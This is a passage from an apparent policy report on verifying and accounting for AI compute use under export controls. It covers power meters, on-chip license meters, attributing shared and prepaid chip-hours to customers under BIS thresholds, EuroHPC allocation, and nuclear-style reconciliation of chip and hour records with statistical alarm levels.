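An inspector can measure power with an external meter without trusting any software on the chip. The chip's built-in power sensors are a poor substitute, even when the operator is honest. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared Nvidia's readings with an external meter on more than 70 chips from 12 generations. The error was about 5 percent of the power drawn, or around 35 watts at 700 watts, whereas Nvidia had stated a fixed error of 5 watts. On the A100 and H100, the sensor also sampled only a quarter of the running time. Repeated runs of one short program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts.

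*PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an external meter, reports that Nvidia's sensors update only about ten times a second. The gaps between updates probably matter less over a month of steady work than in a test that lasts a third of a second. Yang and colleagues reduced the error in measured energy by an average of 35 percent by using better measurement practices.

The same amount of energy can power very different numbers of operations, so even a perfect energy reading doesn't convert precisely into FLOP. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy an A100 needs per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data, and still varied twofold when the format was held at 16 bits.

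They then asked how much hidden work an operator could do without making the energy total look suspicious. They assumed that the inspector had a perfect meter and had confirmed both the declared work and its number format. In one experiment, a chip used about 22 percent of its capacity for declared work and did hidden work worth another 41 percent, yet its total energy matched that of an honest run. In the theoretical worst case, the hidden work was worth 116 percent of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the team measured capacity in the declared format, and hidden work can use a faster one.

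Extra information helps, but the inspector needs a lot of it:

| What the inspector also knows or assumes | Hidden work that power can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | up to 116% |
| The chip's clock speed and memory behavior, and the energy cost of the declared work from re-running it | up to 34% |
| Hidden work resembles the realistic AI workloads the team measured | up to 7.1% |
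| The chip stayed warm and loaded throughout | up to 5.9% |

Each row includes the conditions of the rows above it. The second row's condition cannot currently be met, since Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to observe the clock independently. They estimate that without independent observation, re-running the work leaves the limit at around 100 percent. The third row adds an assumption about the cheater that an inspector cannot verify.

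These figures come from one model of chip and its built-in energy counter. The team has not extended them to a whole data center, where an external meter would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which adds uncertainty. The results are a strong reason not to use power alone to enforce a FLOP limit.

Power use is much better evidence of whether chips are running at all than of their utilization. Heim and colleagues note that a machine draws considerably more power when working than when idle. If an operator reports that a hall was idle in March, a steady high reading from the electricity supplier would be hard to explain. Power readings therefore help to check active seconds, but utilization has to be checked another way.

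### Network taps and other outside sensors

Chips working on one job constantly exchange data. A device called a network tap can copy a random sample of that traffic, which an inspector can compare with what the declared job should produce. Heim and colleagues also propose using ordinary traffic records to identify which machines were working together. Traffic doesn't directly measure the number of operations, but it can reveal a large job missing from the logs.

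Baker and colleagues think the strongest taps would need to capture traffic between individual chips, which would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. Taps further from the chips are easier to add but miss more of the traffic. The comparison also fails if the traffic is encrypted and the operator doesn't share the key.

Other sensors could record temperature or electromagnetic signals. An antenna near the rack might one day provide the clock speed that Kimpson and colleagues need. A sensor inside a data center could also be used to spy on it, so both sides would have to inspect the design and take apart random samples. Good precision might require one sensor per chip, though one per rack would be cheaper and less accurate.

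### Meters inside the chip

A meter built into the chip could count operations as they happen and enforce a limit on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design in which small security blocks hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes. When the allowance is gone, the chip needs a new signed license to continue. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would have fewer than 400 million, which is less than half a percent of the H100's 80 billion.

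If each H100 received an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP, the allowance would last about 29 days at 40 percent utilization and about 58 days at 20 percent. A chip in storage would use none of its allowance, so a stolen chip would arrive with whatever remained. A license with an expiration date would instead slow or stop the chip unless it received a fresh approval, however little it had computed. A supplier could combine the two, using the license to limit how long a diverted chip is useful and the allowance to limit how much work it can do.

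Another design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. The processor monitors the instructions and data going in and out and counts the compute used. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much the design would slow the chip.

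None of this is close to routine use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips in the field have the feature. Baker and colleagues also doubt the security of any meter built into an AI chip. Chip makers have commercial reasons to put speed and release dates ahead of security, and they can't repair most hardware flaws after manufacture. If someone broke the meter on one chip model, an owner might have to replace every chip of that model to restore confidence.

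A foreign partner would have a political objection, since whoever issues the licenses could shut down its data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which a known set of the partner's own chips approves the licenses and the inspector monitors those approvals. A partner is more likely to accept this version because the inspector would learn how much use the partner had authorized but could not block it.

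### Comparing total use with declared work

These meters all produce a total, which may include work that nobody has reported. Heim and colleagues used the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a cloud customer consumed on a particular cluster. The total is an upper limit on the size of any single job on that cluster, even if the provider doesn't know what the customer ran. The provider would also record the rate of use, because a customer might spread a large job across several accounts or companies.

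Baker and colleagues use the term for a stricter test, meant for countries that don't trust each other's records. The inspector first estimates total compute use independently, with sensors outside the chips. The operator then declares its workloads, and the inspector calculates what fraction of the total they account for. The operator passes if the remainder is too small for a prohibited project. Scher and Thiergart describe the same aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

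There are three ways to make the comparison. The simplest is to count active chip-hours, perhaps with electricity meters, and assume that the declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilization)

The 757 H100s run for about 6.6 million chip-hours in a year. Suppose an honest operator declares the full 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the inspector assumes that a well-run job achieves 50 percent utilization. The declared work then accounts for about 5.3 million chip-hours, or 80 percent. The other 20 percent is due to the operator's inefficiency, but to the inspector it looks the same as hidden work.

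Assuming 40 percent would remove the false alarm, but an operator that secretly achieved 50 percent could then finish the declared work in 80 percent of the time. It could use the rest for another 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP while appearing to account for every hour. The inspector could narrow the gap by studying similar jobs on similar clusters. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping slow operators reach the expected efficiency, possibly with compensation.

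A second approach estimates hardware operations from power or other readings and limits how many the operator may claim for each unit of declared work. Later measurements by Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the conversion from energy to operations, the weak point of this approach, is not yet reliable enough. A third approach compares the pattern of power or traffic over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. This might catch work that a total would miss, but someone still has to test whether an operator could imitate the expected pattern.

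For now, counting chip-hours seems the most practical basis. The industry already bills in chip-hours, and several independent records can support the count. Uncertainty about efficiency remains, so this method suits rules that allow a modest unexplained remainder. It also covers only known data centers, so it misses chips moved to an undeclared building.

### Re-running samples

An operator could declare a large fake job to account for chip-hours it spent on something else. To guard against this, the inspector picks random pieces of the declared work, reruns them on trusted machines and compares the results. For a chatbot service, a piece might be a batch of prompts and answers. For a training run, it would be a short stretch between two saved versions of the model.

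Re-running answers can be cheap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates the work of generating text as:

FLOP = 2 × active parameters × batches × sequences per batch × average tokens per sequence

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes. The 2 is there for the same reason as in the TPP formula. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, checking 50 batches a day at 6,000 tokens per sequence takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could do in 65 minutes at its peak rate. That is roughly 0.001 percent of the daily compute at the scale of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. With ten times as many batches and very long sequences, the share rises to about 0.16 percent. The inspector could also use ordinary server processors, about three for the smaller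 check and 275 for the larger one.

As with missing chips, the number of random checks needed depends on the share of false batches and hardly at all on the total number of batches, so checking takes little work even when there are many.

Training is harder to check. Re-running it may reproduce a result only approximately, and an operator might be able to construct saved versions of the model that pass the check without having done the work. Baker and colleagues list tests to catch this as an open research problem. The operator must also trust the machines used for the re-run not to leak its model, and the inspector must trust that nobody has tampered with them. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure a tall order.

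A successful check also confirms only work that the operator declared. It improves the numerator of the fraction but not the denominator, which is the estimate of total use. The remainder could still include undeclared work, so inspectors need to both check declared work and estimate total use.

### Keeping usage data confidential

Customers have good reason to worry about detailed meters. A record of chip-hours can reveal when a company is preparing a new model. Finer readings can reveal much more. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers recovered a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic signals or memory traffic. A government customer might not want a foreign regulator to know even how busy its machines are.

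The simplest way to limit disclosure is to report only totals. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, a provider would send BIS or an accredited auditor each customer's total FLOP twice a year, with supporting records, and would not need to open the customer's data or code. A provider could report even less by tracking chip-hours internally and sending a warning only when a customer passed a set fraction of a limit. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already collect much of this information to run their businesses, though contracts should state clearly how providers will use it.

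But a bare total is only as reliable as the company that calculated it. Secure processing could help, because chips such as the H100 can run a program in a protected area that even the data center's operator can't read. The customer could use this feature to prove a single fact, such as how much compute it used, without revealing its model or code. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated these techniques in production. The proof would also depend on the chip's security, and Baker and colleagues have the same concern about on-chip meters.

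Third-party auditors are the more realistic option in the near term. An auditor could examine detailed logs at the data center, with the operator watching, and send BIS only the totals and any discrepancies. The IAEA handles some monitoring equipment in a similar way, with inspectors reading the devices on site. The partner would still have to trust the auditor, and BIS has not yet set up a system for accrediting auditors. Still, this arrangement would let someone outside the company check the numbers without giving a foreign government the raw data.

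### A quantity does not reveal a purpose

Total FLOP does not show what the compute was used for. The 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example could have trained one large model or hundreds of small ones, answered questions for millions of people, or run climate simulations. A retailer that relies on the recommender exception could use the same amount whether or not it also ran a prohibited chatbot.

Software can sometimes guess the type of work from power, memory use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of AI model, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads. Researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, in more controlled conditions than those of a commercial cloud. Even at 95 percent accuracy, a provider classifying 1,000 jobs would get about 50 wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no systematic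 test of how well such classifiers work when a customer disguises the job.

Low compute use doesn't prove that the purpose is harmless. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute. A meter can help enforce a limit on quantity, but an auditor enforcing a limit on purpose also needs to know who the customer is and have some evidence of what it ran.

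## Dividing shared and prepaid compute among users

A meter reading for a whole data center combines the work of everyone who used it. If two ministries, a university and a startup share the data center, the operator needs other records to divide the total among them. The division determines each customer's bill and shows whether any of them received more compute than a license or contract allowed.

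### From a job to its beneficiary

To establish whose compute it was, the operator links each job to an account, each account to a legal entity, and each entity to its owners and to whoever benefits from the work. Each link needs its own evidence:

| Link | Evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Job to account | Scheduler log showing the user, account, chips, start and end | Several people share a login |
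| Account to legal entity | Signed contract and company registration number | A brand name covers several companies |
| Entity to owners | Ownership chart with percentages | Someone holds shares on another's behalf |
| Entity to beneficiary | Declaration of who the work is for, with client contracts | The customer leaves out a client |

Suppose a job ran on 256 chips in Johor for three days, using 18,432 chip-hours. The log gives an account name, and the contract shows that the account belongs to a Singaporean software company. The ownership chart lists a Shanghai investor with a 30 percent stake. The company's declaration names a Thai hospital as the client. If any of these records were missing, the operator could still bill for the job but couldn't show who had received the compute.

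An operator could check the ownership link by borrowing the checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose for chip exporters' riskier customers. The exporter would collect the names of the customer's directors, executives, significant shareholders and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own the company) and compare them with US sanctions and export blacklists. Commercial software can do most of this work, but it misses owners who don't appear in its data.

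The beneficiary is harder to identify. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. Unusually heavy use by a biology laboratory, for instance, would prompt questions. They rate this check "low" for effectiveness because a sophisticated buyer could set up a front company whose stated business explains the demand. Client contracts are better evidence, although the customer supplies those too.

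Each link also needs a start and end date. If a company in Shanghai bought the whole software firm on June 1, jobs from that day on would belong to a restricted company, even though the account name and staff stayed the same.

### Accounts, dedicated servers and divided chips

On a shared machine, a program called a scheduler decides which jobs run on which chips. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on supercomputers, can require an account for every job and enforce a quota on that account. A quota may limit total chip-hours or the number of chips in use at once. The limit on simultaneous use matters more for a capacity threshold such as BIS's 12 million TPP, because it determines how much of the machine the customer can use at any one time.

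An operator can also set aside whole servers for one customer, which makes it simple to attribute their capacity to that customer. But these customers often run their own scheduler, so the operator may see only one tenant when a reseller has 50 clients. Dedicated servers therefore work well when the customer is the final user, but if the customer is a reseller, the operator also needs the reseller's logs.

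Small customers may need less than one chip. Nvidia's H100 can be split into as many as seven isolated parts, each with its own memory and processing units. The scheduler can record which customer was assigned each part, but TPP is defined for whole chips, so it is unclear how to count one part.

Whether an operator counts whole chips or fractions of them could change whether it needs a license. If a restricted company rents one-seventh of each of 800 H100s, counting whole chips gives 12.7 million TPP, while counting sevenths gives 1.8 million. The operator can avoid this discrepancy by fitting the same 800 sevenths onto 115 chips, which total only 1.8 million TPP even when counted in full.

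A job's location can also change while it is running. Legal 500 notes that customers may share resources and that workloads may move between connected facilities. An operator that lets jobs move has to log each move, or its records will place the customer's usage at the wrong site.

### Charging by reservation or by use

At a hypothetical site with 10,000 identical chips, Partner A reserves 4,000 and keeps 55 percent of them busy on average. Partner B reserves 3,000 and keeps 90 percent busy. The other 3,000 are unreserved. A chip is busy if it is running a job, however efficiently.

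| | Partner A | Partner B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Average chips busy | 2,200 | 2,700 |
| Share of the two partners' reservations | 57% | 43% |
| Share of their use | 45% | 55% |
| 30-day bill at $2 per reserved chip-hour | $5.76 million | $4.32 million |
| 30-day bill if the same total follows use | $4.53 million | $5.55 million |

A reserves more compute than B but uses less. The $2 price is invented, but the pattern would hold at any price. If the operator charged only for the hours when chips are in use, it would have to charge about $2.86 an hour to collect the same revenue, and B would pay $1.23 million more a month because A leaves chips idle.

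Charging by reservation seems fairer when a customer has the chips to itself, since nobody else can use them. It also gives the customer a reason to release chips it doesn't need. Charging by use suits customers who draw on a common pool and can't predict their demand. An operator can combine the two by charging a fee for the reservation and a smaller fee for each hour the chips are in use.

The operator should record both figures, whichever one it bills for. If A were a restricted company and the chips were H100s, its reservation would total 63.3 million TPP, even if A left almost half the chips idle. If a license instead capped the FLOP each partner could use, B would probably reach the cap first.

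### Idle time, shared services and joint jobs

On an average day, 4,900 of the site's chips are busy, 2,100 are reserved but idle, and 3,000 are unreserved. Idle chips that a partner has reserved belong in that partner's capacity record, and unreserved chips belong in the operator's. Broken chips need a separate entry. Otherwise, a partner might pay for chips it couldn't use, and an auditor might mistake chips under repair for low demand.

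Some schedulers can lend idle reserved chips to other customers until the holder wants them back. Those hours count as the borrower's use, but the holder keeps the reservation. If the operator lent 800 of A's idle H100s to a Chinese company, that company would have access to 12.7 million TPP without reserving anything. The safest approach is to limit how many chips such a customer can borrow at once.

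Lending also means two customers may have access to the same chip, so capacity entries can add up to more than 10,000 chips, even though the total hours used can't exceed the hours available.

Operators need a rule for dividing shared services among users. If 210 chips run a chatbot for both partners' staff, and A's staff generate 60 percent of the text, the operator can assign 126 chips to A and 84 to B. Tests and maintenance have no comparable measure of use. The operator might divide them in proportion to reservations for billing, but for compliance it should leave them in a separate account. Auditors should watch the size of that account, because an operator could hide a customer's jobs there.

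A joint job needs a single entry that lists its chip-hours and everyone who benefits. If partners A and B train a model together on 1,000 chips for 30 days, the job takes 720,000 chip-hours. They can split the bill equally, but each ends up with a model that took all 720,000. If each partner has a limit on the size of the model it may train, the full amount should count against both limits. Otherwise, a partner could double its limit by finding a collaborator.

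### Compute that arrives through an intermediary

BIS counts indirect access toward its threshold too. Suppose an operator rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company:

700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400 TPP

This is under the 12 million threshold. A Singaporean developer then rents another 100 H100s at the same data center and uses them to train models for the Chinese company:

800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP

The operator now needs a license, even though it has not rented any more compute to the Chinese company. To learn that it needs one, it has to ask the developer who its clients are.

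The answer may not be enough to determine how many chips to count. If the developer rents 300 H100s and claims to use 100 for the Chinese company, the operator needs evidence of the split. A separate account for that client's work would support counting 100. Without one, a cautious operator would count all 300, bringing the total to 1,000 chips and 15.8 million TPP.

A monthly average can also hide a violation. If the developer rents its 100 chips for only 10 days in a 30-day month, the average is about 733 chips, below the 758 needed to cross the threshold. But the total is 800 during those 10 days, so the operator should record the highest number of chips accessible at one time.

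Both rentals in this example serve the same Chinese company. If they served two different restricted customers, the operator would also have to decide whether to add their compute together, which is an unsettled question.

The hardest case is probably a developer that trains one model and sells it to many customers, since supplying a model to a restricted company also counts. Suppose it used 5,000 chips for training, and one of its 1,000 customers is in Beijing. Counting all 5,000 chips would require a license for a single subscription, while counting a thousandth of them, or five chips, would make the control easy to avoid. The rule's preamble, as Holland & Knight quote it, contains no formula for choosing between these methods.

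Contracts are the main way to get the information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing agreements may not entitle operators to it. An operator may have to amend its agreement with the developer, which may then have to do the same with its own clients. The new terms could require the developer to name each client before work starts and keep each client's jobs in a separate account. They could also forbid resale without the operator's consent and require approved resellers to accept the same terms.

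Megaspeed's customers include Chinese companies, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but the records that Reuters reviewed named no end users. A duty to name clients would at least have given investigators a list to check.

BIS has already attached a condition of this kind to hardware sales. In January 2026, it required the final recipients of certain chips licensed for export to China to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). This makes the recipients responsible for screening but doesn't give the American seller a way to see whether the screening works.

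### Customers who use several providers

An operator's records cover only its own machines. If a restricted company rents 500 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, each operator sees only 7.9 million of the company's 23.7 million TPP.

Section 744.24 counts access at one data center or a linked group, so the three rentals might not require a license if the sites are separate. If the rule instead capped each customer's total compute, no operator could tell on its own whether a customer had exceeded the cap. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that cloud providers share information through a common platform, as banks do to detect fraud.

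Their model is section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets American financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary, and the law protects institutions that follow its procedures from being sued over what they share.

The comparison is limited because banks use the provision when something already looks suspicious, and three ordinary rentals of 500 chips might not. To find them, a central body would need routine totals from every provider, filed under a common identifier such as the registration number of the customer's ultimate parent, so that three subsidiaries with different names would not be counted as three customers.

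Providers may object that their totals would reveal their sales to competitors. The central body could keep the figures confidential and alert providers only when a customer passed a limit. Participation is a bigger problem, because an operator that attracts customers by asking few questions has little reason to join, so a voluntary platform could miss the providers that matter most. BIS could make participation a condition of licenses for new chips, although operators that already have enough chips would feel less pressure to join.

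Reports would also have to arrive more often than the twice-yearly totals that Avellar and Grunewald propose. In three months, 1,500 H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a customer could finish a large amount of work before anyone added up the reports. Splitting a single training run among three companies' data centers would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Work such as answering users' questions or running separate experiments is much easier to split.

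### Hours and credits granted in advance

A supplier may grant compute before the partner is ready to use it, either as chip-hours or as credits to spend at the supplier's prices. A grant of chip-hours should name the chip model. A grant of credits should also state a conversion rate, because if the price of an H100-hour halves, the same credits buy twice as much computing.

An unused balance resembles a crate of chips in storage, except that its owner can spend it from anywhere and much faster than the supplier expected. Take a grant of 6 million H100-hours for one year:

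| How the partner spends 6 million hours | H100s running at once | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the year | 685 | 10.8 million |
| All in one 30-day month | 8,333 | 131.9 million |

If the holder were a restricted company, using the hours evenly would keep it under BIS's threshold, while saving them all to use in one month would put it 11 times over. The supplier also has to cap the number of chips the partner can use at once, because the size of the grant does not limit this.

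Releasing the hours in installments reduces the number at risk. With four quarterly installments of 1.5 million hours each, the supplier could stop after the first if the partner refused to say who was using the hours. But the partner could use up an installment in 30 days by running 2,083 chips continuously, so the cap is still needed.

Expiry dates keep partners from building up large reserves, but a strict deadline can encourage waste. A partner with 300,000 hours left in the last week of the quarter may run pointless jobs to avoid losing them. Letting it carry over a small share, perhaps 10 percent, would weaken that incentive while still preventing large reserves.

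The simplest rule is to forbid all transfers and resale of compute hours. If a group of universities or ministries needs to move hours among its members, the supplier can check the recipient before approving each transfer, then record the hours under the recipient's name. Credit codes that work for anyone who enters them are a poor choice for restricted compute, because the supplier may not know who is using them.

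Suppliers can also reclaim hours that a partner is unlikely to use and offer them to others. This is reasonable if the supplier gave the hours away and warns the partner first. If the partner bought the hours, the supplier should refund them. The partner may also have a good reason for the delay, since research often comes in bursts and a late data set can leave a laboratory with nothing to run for months.

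Whatever the terms, the supplier needs a balance for each partner:

closing balance = opening balance + hours granted + transfers in − hours used − hours expired − hours reclaimed − transfers out

A partner might start a quarter with 200,000 compute hours and receive another 1.5 million. If it uses 1.1 million, returns 200,000 and loses 100,000 to expiry, it ends the quarter with 300,000. Listing expired and returned hours separately keeps the supplier from reporting them as use.

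### How EuroHPC divides its supercomputers

European governments have been sharing supercomputers for years through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body in Luxembourg that buys the machines and funds access to them. Its board consists of the European Commission, 36 participating states and three private members, according to Wood's *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (2025). National supercomputing centers host and operate the machines.

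EuroHPC divides each machine's capacity into two shares before it allocates time to users. It manages the EU's share, which ranges from 35 to 50 percent, according to PRACE, a partnership of European supercomputing organizations. The rest goes to the host country or the group of countries that helped pay for the machine. On a 10,000-chip machine, the EU's share would be between 30.7 million and 43.8 million chip-hours a year. Because a research group may win time from both shares, the host needs a separate account for each grant of time, even when the same people run the jobs.

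For machines acquired after 2020, users of the EU's share can come from universities, research institutes, public authorities and industry. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* requires them to be "established or located" in an EU country or a country associated with one of two EU funding programs. BIS's test depends on where the user's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company's French subsidiary could meet the European test and still count as restricted under the American rule. A European center with American chips may therefore need to collect ownership records that the European test doesn't require.

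EuroHPC asks for more evidence as the grants get larger:

| Type of access | How users get it |
|---|---|
| Playground | First come, first served, within two working days, for small firms and new users |
| Benchmark and Development | Applications considered monthly |
| Regular | Two deadlines in 2026, March 30 and September 4 |
| Extreme Scale | Two rounds a year, with about three months of evaluation |

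The Playground terms come from EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*, and the 2026 dates from EuroCC Greece's *EuroHPC JU announced 2026 call deadlines*. For Extreme Scale access, EuroHPC JU requires applicants to justify their need for a very large allocation and their capacity to use it. According to a University of Stuttgart guide, applicants must submit test results showing that their program runs well, and projects can last one year and can be renewed. Testing applicants' ability to use the time should leave fewer hours unused.

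Some users get computing time through a board decision. On November 12, 2026, EuroHPC JU published its board's endorsement of 2027 and 2028 access for Destination Earth, an EU project that is building a digital model of the planet. Outsiders can use these published decisions to see who has been granted time before it is used, but they would need figures from the host centers' schedulers to learn how much the project actually uses.

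EuroHPC and 18 EU countries have agreed to jointly buy access to as many as seven planned "AI gigafactories", according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Construction is due to start in 2027, and each site should begin operating within 18 months of its contract being signed. The buyers will need to agree on how to divide the computing hours and what happens to each country's share if a site opens late or a government has no projects ready.

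## Reconciling the records and following up differences

Reconciliation means comparing a record with a physical count, or with another record of the same thing, and looking for the cause of any difference. Operators and suppliers of AI compute can borrow the method from nuclear inspectors, who have long used it to check that nobody has removed uranium or plutonium from a plant.

### Book stock and physical stock

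At the end of each period, a nuclear plant's operator works out how much material should be there and then measures how much there is. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, a glossary entry based on the International Atomic Energy Agency's definitions, gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical stock at the end. The part in parentheses is the book stock, the amount that should be there according to the records.

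How inspectors treat a difference depends on the material. Some areas of a plant hold only sealed items, such as finished fuel assemblies, which people can count one by one. MUF there should be zero, and any other result points to a problem, if only an accounting mistake. Other areas handle powders and liquids in bulk. Every measurement of weight or concentration has some error, and a little material stays behind in the equipment, so inspectors expect a nonzero MUF even when nobody has taken anything. They can notice a theft only if it is large compared with the measurement error. That is a serious weakness in a large plant, where a tiny percentage of the year's throughput would be enough for a weapon.

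AI chips can be counted as individual items, because each has a serial number and nobody can remove part of one unnoticed. Computing time is more like bulk material. It is measured from logs and meters that never agree perfectly, so the accounts will rarely balance to the hour.

### Balancing the chips

Take an invented data center that starts the year with 8,000 H100s:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
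| Physical count on January 1 | 8,000 |
| Received during the year | + 2,250 |
| Sent to other approved sites | − 160 |
| Written off after failing | − 47 |
| Book stock on December 31 | 10,043 |
| Physical count on December 31 | 10,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 43 |

The shortfall of 43 can hide larger differences, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The staff might have failed to find 55 listed chips and found 12 unlisted ones. Those 12 could be replacements that someone installed without updating the record, in which case 12 of the 55 are the failed chips they replaced. The operator therefore has to compare the two lists of serial numbers as well as the totals. The operator also has to explain any surplus, since unlisted chips may have come from an unreported delivery.

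The most likely innocent explanation for the 43 missing chips is ordinary failure. The fleet averaged about 9,000 chips over the year. At the replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the operator would have replaced about 41. It has already written off 47. If the missing 43 had also failed, the total would be 90, more than twice the expected number.

That rate is only a rough guide because it is based on fewer than five replacements a year at one center. CNAS's guess of 5 percent would mean about 450 replacements at this site. The operator's own record from earlier years would be a better standard. A failed chip should still be traceable, so a high failure rate could explain missing paperwork but not a missing chip.

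The missing chips' serial numbers also help explain the gap. If 40 of the 43 chips came from the same five eight-chip servers, someone probably moved or removed whole machines. If all 43 came from different servers, unrecorded repairs are more likely.

### Balancing the hours

Now suppose the same data center closes its books on computing time for a 30-day month. It has 10,000 chips, and the month has 720 hours, so 7.2 million accelerator-hours were available. These figures are also invented:

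| Entry | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 7,200,000 |
| Billed to customers | − 5,400,000 |
| Idle | − 1,350,000 |
| In maintenance | − 290,000 |
| Unexplained | 160,000 |

The unexplained hours equal 222 chips running all month. This calculation uses the 10,000 chips that staff counted. Using the book figure of 10,043 would add 30,960 hours to the gap, so the operator should settle the chip count before balancing the hours.

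A hidden customer could have used the 160,000 hours, but so could many ordinary events. Chips spend time starting up between jobs, customers get refunds for jobs that crash, and clocks on different machines disagree. Each entry in the balance therefore has its own error. Suppose the typical error is 90,000 hours for billed time, 100,000 for idle time and 50,000 for maintenance. Adding these would give 240,000 hours, but independent errors partly cancel, so statisticians add their squares and take the square root:

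√(90,000² + 100,000² + 50,000²) ≈ 144,000 hours

The typical error is 2 percent of the available hours, or 200 chips running all month. The gap of 160,000 chip-hours is only 1.1 times that. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest operator would see a gap at least this large in about 13 percent of months, so it could easily be noise.

How often an honest operator would see this gap depends on what the stated error means. Here 2 percent is one standard deviation, the typical size of the error. If an operator instead meant that the error almost never exceeds 2 percent, one standard deviation would be about half as large, and the gap would appear in only about 1 or 2 percent of months. Some methods have no known error. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study measures how often power readings falsely suggest a training run, so nobody can yet set a sound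 alarm level for those readings.

A perfect balance can also be misleading. If the operator calculates idle time by subtracting everything else from the total, the unexplained hours will always be zero. Idle time has to be measured separately, preferably by a method the operator doesn't control. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on export-control audits, advises auditors to consider who supplied each document and what reasons they might have to mislead.

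Other comparisons need no statistics. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, a provider would add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours it billed. A BIS computer system would also compare exporters' customer checks with licenses and shipping records. It would flag any large customer whose file was missing or named the wrong facility, and an official would review the case.

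### Setting an alarm level

The alarm threshold for missing chips should be zero. Even one missing serial number should prompt at least a question, although three missing chips don't justify the same response as 300.

For hours, someone has to decide how large a gap should set off an alarm. A low level produces many false alarms, while a high level lets more hidden use pass. This table shows the choices for the invented data center, with monthly accounts and a typical error of 144,000 hours:

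| Alarm level, in typical errors | Alarm level, in chips running all month | False alarms at an honest site | Hidden use caught 95% of the time, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | About two a year | 529 |
| 1.64 | 329 | One every 20 months | 658 |
| 2 | 400 | One every 44 months | 729 |
| 3 | 600 | One every 62 years | 929 |

The values in the last column are higher than the alarm level because errors can also hide part of the secret use. If the alarm level were 400 chips and someone secretly ran exactly 400, the measured gap would fall below the alarm level half the time.

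An alarm at twice the typical error seems reasonable for a site of this size. It would probably catch a hidden customer with 758 H100s, enough to cross BIS's remote-access threshold, but would usually miss one with 200. The gap of 160,000 hours would not set off this alarm, though the operator should still record it.

Larger sites are harder to monitor as a whole. In a data center with 50,000 chips and the same 2 percent error, the typical error is 1,000 chips, so the alarm would catch a hidden customer using 758 chips only about 11 percent of the time. Reconciling the records separately for five halls of 10,000 chips each would restore the original sensitivity, as long as the customer used chips in only one hall. But the site would then have five chances of a false alarm each month instead of one.

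Better measurements help more than a lower alarm level. If the operator halved the error to 1 percent, an alarm set at twice the typical error would catch 365 hidden chips as reliably as it now catches 729, with no more false alarms. In this example, idle time has the largest error, so the operator should improve that measurement first.

### Small gaps that repeat

A gap that looks like noise in one month can become convincing if it recurs. Random errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of months. A hidden customer adds to the total every month. If the invented data center had the same gap of 160,000 hours each time, the running total would look like this:

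| Months | Total gap, in hours | Typical error in the total | Gap divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 | 144,000 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 640,000 | 288,000 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1,280,000 | 407,000 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 1,920,000 | 499,000 | 3.8 |

No single month's difference would reach the alarm level of twice the typical error, but by the end of the year chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the differences. The operator should therefore check a running total as well as each month's difference. Testing the total every month creates more chances of a false alarm, so a higher alarm level, perhaps three typical errors, makes sense. The total would pass that level in the eighth month.

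This reasoning fails if the error isn't random. A billing system that always drops the last few minutes of a job would produce a gap in the same direction every month, so the running total would make an honest operator look guilty. An auditor can test for this by running a job for a known time on a known number of chips, then checking how many hours appear in the accounts. The operator can then correct for any consistent shortfall.

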